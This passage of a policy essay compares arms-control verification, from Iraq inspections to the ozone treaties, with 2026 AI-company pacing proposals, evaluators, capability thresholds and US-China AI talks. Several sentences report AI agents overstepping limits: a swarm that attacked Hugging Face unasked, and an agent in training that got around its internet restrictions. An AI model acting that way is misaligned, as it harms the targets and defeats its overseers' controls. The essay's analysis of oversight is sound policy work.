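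Now suppose that B has kept working during the talks, raising its chance of success to 30 per cent. A now needs a 71 per cent chance of detection, up from 38, and the deal fails if inspections would let A take more than 64, down from 70. B's progress has made closer inspection necessary while lowering the level of inspection at which the deal fails. (The figures are invented, and inspections that weaken B would raise the detection requirement a little further.) Coe and Vaynman make the same point about nuclear technology, where a more proficient state needs closer monitoring because a secret effort would succeed sooner.

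The model also implies that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a side was complying, however valuable a breakout was and however slowly the other side could respond. With perfect monitoring, A would learn immediately if B armed and would respond just as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. This assumes that the deal does not slow A's response the way the moratorium of 1958–61 slowed the American return to nuclear testing.

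### The evidence from Iraq, air forces and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. They chose these cases for their variety. Together, the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a weapons site. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging plots to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took his resistance as proof that he had weapons to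 hide, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Between the world wars, governments agreed to limit battleships, which spies and reporters could count, but never agreed to limit air forces. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, so any limit on air forces would have needed inspectors. The Allies had shown in Germany after 1919 that close supervision could work. But Britain refused to accept such supervision at home because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If inspections had revealed this to France, France would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

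The INF talks allow a comparison within a single negotiation. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later concluded it could not accept them on its own territory. The second round succeeded after American officials devised narrower checks, including a sensor at a factory exit that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Gorbachev's government decided that its own generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

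This evidence is strongest for Iraq and British rearmament, where officials explained their fears in private. It is weaker for the INF Treaty, because Soviet policy was changing in so many ways at once that a new view of inspections may have resulted from Gorbachev's wish for a deal.

### Replies to the theory

The model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* allows only one state to arm, but its main results hold when an appendix extends it to two.

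Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that verification is a proper concern but first asks why adversaries negotiate at all. By the early 1980s, for example, satellites could have verified much of a proposed freeze on launchers, but Reagan did not want one. Coe and Vaynman would answer that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it at less expense by agreement, but this argument is hard to apply when each side expects to win the race.

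Vaynman has since added a political condition. In *Enemies in Agreement*, she counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that rivals become more likely to sign when upheaval in one country makes the other unsure of its intentions. A government that is certain its enemy will cheat sees no point in a deal, but one that has begun to doubt this may take the risk, provided inspections are strict. Her argument fits the INF Treaty well.

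### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had unilaterally ended the American offensive programme in 1969 because his advisers thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal.

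The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme. From the mid-1970s it did much of the work in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Iraq's biological programme also stayed largely hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

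The convention fits poorly with Coe and Vaynman's theory, which predicts no deal where cheating is tempting and hard to see. The most likely explanation is that the United States thought a breakout would be worth little and signed because it had nothing to lose. Moscow evidently valued the weapons more highly. The later history fits the theory better. In the 1990s the parties negotiated a system of inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets.

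This build-up came after signature, so it did not weaken the terms of the ban, but it meant that one side largely did not observe them for about 17 years. The other side suffered little military harm because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Such a deterrent would offer little protection if a secret advance could overcome it.

### When cheating is worth money

Countries negotiating environmental treaties also keep producing what the treaty will limit, but a country that gets ahead gains sales, not the power to defeat its rivals. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants and propellants that destroy the ozone layer. Industrial countries had to return to their 1986 levels and later halve them. Formal talks opened only in December 1986, so producers had almost no chance to raise the baseline by increasing output after the talks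 began. Hughes had also used a baseline from before the negotiations to limit battleships in 1921.

As in 1921, one party won an exception for work in progress. The Soviet Union could add to its baseline the output of factories already begun or contracted for under its economic plan, up to a per-person limit. Developing countries got a ten-year delay and a baseline set by their future consumption, averaged over 1995–97. The protocol capped that baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person, which limited how much they could gain by increasing consumption beforehand.

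The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. It again based developing countries' baselines on future years, this time without a per-person cap.

| | Years of HFC output or use that count | Added from the older HCFC baseline | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–13 | 15% | 10% cut in 2019 |
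| China and most developing countries | 2020–22 | 65% | freeze in 2024 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2024–26 | 65% | freeze in 2028 |

(HCFCs are an earlier generation of refrigerants that the protocol was already phasing out.)

If a country in China's group produces an extra 10 tonnes in each of the three baseline years, its annual allowance rises by 10 tonnes during the freeze and by less after each later cut. By the end of 2044, those 30 extra tonnes will have added 164 tonnes to its total allowance. The fixed HCFC share of the baseline weakens this incentive only by making the gain a smaller proportion of the total allowance.

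There is little evidence that producers acted on this. Trade reports described Chinese manufacturers selling refrigerants cheaply in 2020–22 to win a larger share of the coming quotas. But a company can take sales from a rival without raising the country's total, and the pandemic disrupted demand in the same years. India's baseline years run through 2026, so it is too early to judge its group. In a related case, plants that could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas, appear to have produced more of it in order to destroy it.

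Governments could set generous baselines because mistakes were tolerable. A higher baseline means more warming, but nobody can use surplus refrigerant to coerce a neighbour. Slow detection was also tolerable. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, began to rise around 2013. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 from air samples and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The five years of undetected cheating slightly delayed the recovery of the ozone layer, whereas a country violating an arms agreement could complete a breakout in that time.

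### Checking and stakes together

The table below sorts cases by how the parties could check a limit and by how much a party could have gained by breaking out of it, with larger gains on the right. Capital ships belong on the right because both the American and Japanese navies thought a modest change in the ratio could decide a war. INF missiles belong on the left because long-range weapons would still have deterred an attack. Soviet biological weapons are harder to place, but they are on the right because the temptation to cheat depends on what the cheater thinks the weapon is worth.

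| | Modest gain from a breakout | Possibly decisive gain |
|---|---|---|
| Parties can check from outside | CFCs: cheating found late, then largely stopped | Capital ships: limits without inspectors from 1922 to 1936 |
| Parties can check with inspections they will accept | INF missiles: complete ban, verified on site | Iran's declared enrichment plants under the 2015 agreement: limits kept until after the United States left |
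| Parties cannot check, or refuse the inspections needed | Slightly overweight warships: a risk the naval powers accepted | Air forces between the wars: no limit; Iraq: no lasting deal, then war; Soviet biological weapons: ban signed and secretly broken |

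## AI companies that call for a slower pace while building new models

The parties in the arms control cases were governments. In the second half of 2026, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, began asking for limits on their own work while continuing to train and sell new models. They had no treaty to negotiate, but what they built in these months will affect where any later limit starts.

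### Calls and releases, July to December 2026

In July, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the pressure on companies not to slow down alone. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which had sharply accelerated progress since the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

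He also said that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. On this view, some scaling has to come before a limit so that safety researchers have the systems they need to study. The test ban talks offer some support, since seismologists learned to tell explosions from earthquakes largely by recording more explosions. But the same argument could be made every year, because next year's models will probably be more informative than this year's.

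Sam Altman's OpenAI, Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and neither measure limits how capable a model may be.

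The table lists these calls alongside what the companies built. The dates of Anthropic's internal models come from METR, as reported by The Indian Express. The release dates come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary hostile to Anthropic, and from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

| | Calls and pledges | Building and pauses |
|---|---|---|
| July–August | employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Anthropic finishes training an internal model; OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
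| September | Amodei's first essay (12th); White House accord (29th) | Anthropic finishes another internal model and releases Claude Opus 5.5 (22nd); OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models |
| October | Anthropic agrees to let METR assess its models and safety practices | Anthropic finishes a third internal model; Google starts releasing its Gemini 4 models |
| November | OpenAI proposes a shared measure of capability (22nd); Amodei's second essay and OpenAI's statement (30th) | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9th) and postpones its next large training run; Google releases Gemini 4 Neon (18th) |
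| Early December | no shared limit in force | Anthropic's training run still postponed |

### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI stopped more than Anthropic did. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, for models it was preparing to release. In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, it said it would stop other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" (inference means running a trained model) for its most capable models. This wording allowed it to keep working on weaker models. OpenAI later said that the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. By late November it had test scores for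 GPT-6.2 and another internal model, though the scores don't show how much of the models' training came after the pause.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work had not progressed enough. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work and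 that more than 100 others would follow. Anthropic continued to research new capabilities and sell existing models.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. The best evidence of a real delay is that Anthropic disclosed it to investors on 26 October, before its stock market listing, when a false statement would have carried legal risk.

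Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may matter that much for competition between them, but it probably does much less for safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modelled the delay's effect. He estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

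### How fast capability grew

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the only outside measurement of a company's pace in these months, is the source of the estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, with access to internal data on training and on unreleased models. They found that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the trend from March 2024 to that month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

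The estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain. It gave little weight to an informal poll in which employees thought the latest internal model made them 12 times as productive.

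Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97 on one indicator.

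If METR's central estimate is right, every six months a law takes to pass now allows about as much progress as a year did before. Anthropic called for restraint during its fastest measured growth, so the call had not yet slowed the company down. This does not prove bad faith, since Amodei gave the acceleration as his main reason for the call.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's first proposal was embedded evaluators, outside experts with continuing access to a company much like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. His precedent is the supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI followed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants the law to require them at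 every frontier company.

This measure sets no ceiling that further scaling could raise, but delay still makes the evaluators' job harder. If they arrive after AI systems have taken over much of the research, they will have more activity to follow, and people will have written or discussed less of it. They will also have missed the period when they could have learned what normal progress looked like.

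The access has limits. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, welcomed the commitment but thinks it has not fully held up in practice, because companies have intellectual property to protect. METR's separate assessment, which began before this scheme, met the same difficulty. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He replied that publishing the causes of the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

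McCandlish's reply describes a commercial version of Coe and Vaynman's problem, in which inspection reveals more than whether a party is complying and the extra knowledge helps a rival. The INF negotiators avoided this problem by using a sensor that revealed little beyond whether a missile was banned. An evaluator who sees everything but publishes only a verdict could similarly limit what rivals learn. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluator. METR acknowledged that readers of its redacted report had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

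### A wait before new models help with research

Amodei's second essay proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that trains a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. Safety work would be exempt. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks this is not yet possible but may be soon.

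Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier, and the company decides which research counts as safety work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that the wait is hopelessly short. He supposes that AI might need six more generations after self-improvement takes off to reach dangerous levels. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months under a rule requiring two to three months per model.

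A wait has more effect as development speeds up. The table shows how many generations of models a company could produce in a year if each generation had to help build the next and no useful work happened during the wait.

| Time needed to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 months | 6.0 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 weeks | 26 | 13 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

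Anthropic finished three internal models between July and October, so the middle row may be plausible. But the table overstates the effect, because people and older models keep working during a wait. Lifland, who accounts for this, estimates that applying a 60- to 90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Both estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

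Further scaling before the law takes effect would raise the capability level at which the wait begins to matter. A company could presumably keep using any model that was already helping with research by then, and the better that model is, the less the company loses by leaving its successor idle for two or three months. A company could also exploit the word "significantly" by making many small improvements and arguing that none was large enough to count. The wait would therefore be more effective if the law measured improvements from a fixed date that had already passed, as Hughes did with warship keels in 1921.

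### Thresholds tied to safeguards

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model above a given level of capability until its developer has improved safety and security to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Diario TI notes that the essay suggests no values for them.

A build-up matters more here, because an agency choosing its first threshold would find it awkward to set one below models that millions of people already use. The agency would have to order companies to withdraw those models, so it would more likely set the threshold just above the best model on sale. American negotiators did much the same in SALT I, when they accepted a ceiling that Soviet building had raised. The safeguards requirement offers some protection, since an agency could demand better monitoring of models already released. That would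 work only if adequate safeguards existed, and Amodei wants to slow down partly because they do not yet exist for much more capable systems.

### OpenAI's limits and how it would measure them

OpenAI made a similar proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay was published. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. At each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

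To set the thresholds, OpenAI would combine other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), even though they show competitors where the company stands. The scores below come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and lower is better. The middle column converts them into the typical probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

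| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI says it observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | unknown, but it expects new abilities |

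Small changes in the score can accompany large changes in what a model can do, and Pachocki stresses that it was not obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores. He wants developers to agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. He thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

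Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* lists:

1. Companies use different test data and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
2. The score does not correspond to any task that people care about.
3. It misses improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning.
4. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor a small gain may bring a large leap in ability.

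The third problem is the most serious for a limit. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit set at GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have done little to restrain the company until late 2025, just as the 1972 freeze on launchers did little to restrain warheads. Some of the similarity may only reflect changes in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations, but it has not specified how much they would count.

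The proposal also lacks a first limit, a verifier and a penalty, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, and OpenAI calculates its scores on internal code that outsiders cannot check. Because the first limit is undecided, each company has a reason to pass the likely figure before the others agree on it. If the best model's score falls from 0.76 to 0.70 during the discussions, few companies will sign a limit of 0.74.

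Publishing the scores could weaken this incentive. If every developer did so, negotiators could use the November 2026 scores as a baseline and give no credit for later progress. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common measure, and Mowshowitz has urged Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores.

### Does a company have to lead in order to influence the rules?

Anthropic says it builds technology it considers dangerous because a careful company at the frontier makes the others more careful. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a good practice, some recruits tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic because of it, and the rivals then copy the practice to attract staff and customers. He says "there is a real tension here", because a leading company has more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He rejects a pause partly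 because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

OpenAI's decision to match the commitment on evaluators supports this account. But a practice is easier to copy when it requires little sacrifice, and nothing comparable has yet happened with the greater sacrifice of delaying a model. Mowshowitz objects that a leader draws others into racing for more capable models as well as safer practices. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks the effect is weaker. The argument for leading depends on whether the extra influence outweighs the extra pressure on everyone else, and nobody has measured either.

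Another, simpler reason for Anthropic to keep building models is that it can sell them. This weakens any comparison with the unfinished American battleships of 1921, which Hughes could offer to scrap partly because finishing them would have been so expensive.

Another objection is that strict rules would protect the companies that ask for them. David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company, made the same complaint about Amodei's second essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that leading companies can afford lawyers to shape the rules and can then use those rules to keep others out. Amodei's principles would apply only to frontier companies, which answers the complaint for most small firms but not for one about to catch up. When that firm reached the threshold, the incumbents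 would already have safety teams, evaluators and a working relationship with the agency. The objection is stronger if the first threshold sits just above the incumbents' current models, because they would have reached that level without the checks a newcomer would face. This concern supports legislating early as much as it supports not legislating.

### The antitrust suit

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal risk. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Such an agreement would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and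 do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

The statements are awkward for the defendants. Amodei had written that some conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and none exists. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint presents these statements as an offer, an acceptance and evidence that the companies knew the risk.

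These are allegations, and the plaintiffs may struggle to show that any company slowed down. The suit could still affect how companies behave. Each can safely delay its own model, but it most needs a promise that rivals will delay theirs too, and that promise may be illegal. A law that imposed the same wait on everyone would remove this problem. Until Congress passes one, the threat of damages gives companies another reason to make only small concessions that don't depend on rivals doing the same.

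### A pledge that came to depend on Anthropic's lead

Anthropic's experience with its own rules suggests how competition affects such concessions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy links the development of more capable models to safeguards, and it used to include a promise to pause if the safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. Amodei has said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for a pause may seldom be met, and is least likely to be met in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

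Britain had learned a similar lesson when it cancelled battle cruisers in 1918 and the Americans kept building. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure is better off revising it openly. By revising its promise, Anthropic was more honest about what it would do, but it also showed rivals that they could weaken its restraint by catching up.

Anthropic's later offers fit the same pattern. In June it suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on the agreements on intermediate-range missiles. According to Scientific American, the leading laboratories would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The magazine also quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that this was "a genuine call to slow down". The steps Anthropic took in November did not depend on other laboratories, but they were much smaller, lasting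 six weeks for one stage of training and 14 days for each new model. A company that sincerely preferred mutual restraint would act this way, but so would one that wanted credit for restraint without giving up much.

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model does not fit the cynical reading. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic accepted a substantial disadvantage on its own, starting in the same month that it weakened its written promise. However, this is the company's own account, and it could still have used the model internally while holding back the release.

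The new policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably crossed it already. McCandlish said in November that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

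## The United States and China: AI talks without a halt

American officials often cite China as the reason they cannot make AI companies slow down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes the remark in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues for discussing a slowdown with Beijing.

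Bessent leads the American side in AI talks with China. So far the talks have produced a promise about nuclear weapons, a plan for a channel to report incidents and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. Neither government has publicly proposed a cap on what AI models can do, so there is no limit yet for scaling to undermine. But the build-up on both sides affects what each would accept if they ever negotiated one.

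### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In California in 2023, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, first discussed the dangers of AI. A large American delegation went to Geneva in May 2024 to continue the talks. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and wanted to discuss export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

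In Lima that November, the two presidents still reached a small agreement that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found little interest.

That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly explored reviving the idea of an emergency channel. In this case, the build-up in AI capabilities helped diplomacy because it gave both governments a specific threat to worry about.

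| | What the meeting produced | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | nothing | whether China shared the American concerns |
| Lima, November 2024 | human control of nuclear use | every other use of AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | follow-up talks on AI risks | the form of an emergency channel |
| Washington, September 2026 | a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | which incidents count |
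| Shenzhen, November 2026 | an oral understanding on military decisions | definitions and a written text |

The White House announced the dialogue and the channel on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

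Bessent planned to talk with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Shenzhen about the channel and common standards for testing models. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's call for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but announces no testing standard or limit. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them, according to a Romanian report of the interview, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

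The next day Bessent described a more specific result. He said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the summit included this agreement.

Better AI could erode that understanding even if both governments observe it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. As the machine gets faster, waiting for a person becomes a greater disadvantage. An officer could approve every operation, as the understanding requires, without time to question any.

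### What grew during the talks

American models improved quickly during 2026, as the previous section described, and Chinese companies kept fairly close. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The release made American developers nervous after months when they had seemed to be pulling ahead, according to *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk podcast on Chinese technology.

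Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. An analysis published by ChinaTalk suggests adding about two months, because Epoch counts from public release and American companies often wait longer to release their best models. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.

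The United States has tried to preserve that advantage through export controls, but its policy has changed repeatedly. In 2025 both countries escalated their trade restrictions and then negotiated to remove them. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of that year Washington was holding back new controls for fear of upsetting the truce. In December 2025 the administration dropped its presumption against selling China the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) lists the conditions: testing in the United States before export, a limit of half the volume sold to American customers, and a 25 per cent tariff.

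Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, but Beijing indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. According to The Washington Times, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, testified that no sale had gone through by May. In November Bessent still described a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips.

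On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its chip controls again. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving customers in China must now identify the end users before they can obtain chips. Sales to five other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licences because American officials think buyers there may pass the chips on. Bessent had wanted such a rule for months. The new controls came just after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The Americans had accused the suspected spy's employer of helping to divert chips.

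China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China has strong ones available because it dominates the supply of rare earths, which missiles and drones require, and because American data centres use many Chinese components. China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The wider trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027.

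### Why neither government will slow down first

Bessent's reason for not pausing would disappear if China stopped. In the first section's terms, he describes a stag hunt, in which good evidence of Chinese restraint might be enough for the United States to pause. Trump has described something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". If he believes this, he has a reason to keep building even if China stops. He also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

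The administration has nevertheless delayed some American models. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and that it runs an unpublished system similar to licensing. The system exempts Chinese open-weight models. The administration has therefore been willing to slow the release of American models without a promise from China, though not the research behind them.

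China denies that it is in the same AI race as the United States. It says it wants specialised AI throughout its economy, not an all-powerful system, and presents the American pursuit of one as a threat to the world. Sullivan largely believes this account of China's aims, and thinks those aims are why Chinese officials found American warnings about losing control of AI abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, does not believe it. He points out that leading Chinese developers have complained about their lack of computing power, and that some have said they may never catch up. If China cannot compete at the frontier, it has good reason to say it does not want to.

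China also distrusts American motives for proposing limits. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a similar exchange in Beijing, where its author met Communist Party advisers and the heads of AI laboratories. When he mentioned the decade of nuclear diplomacy that followed the Cuban missile crisis, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

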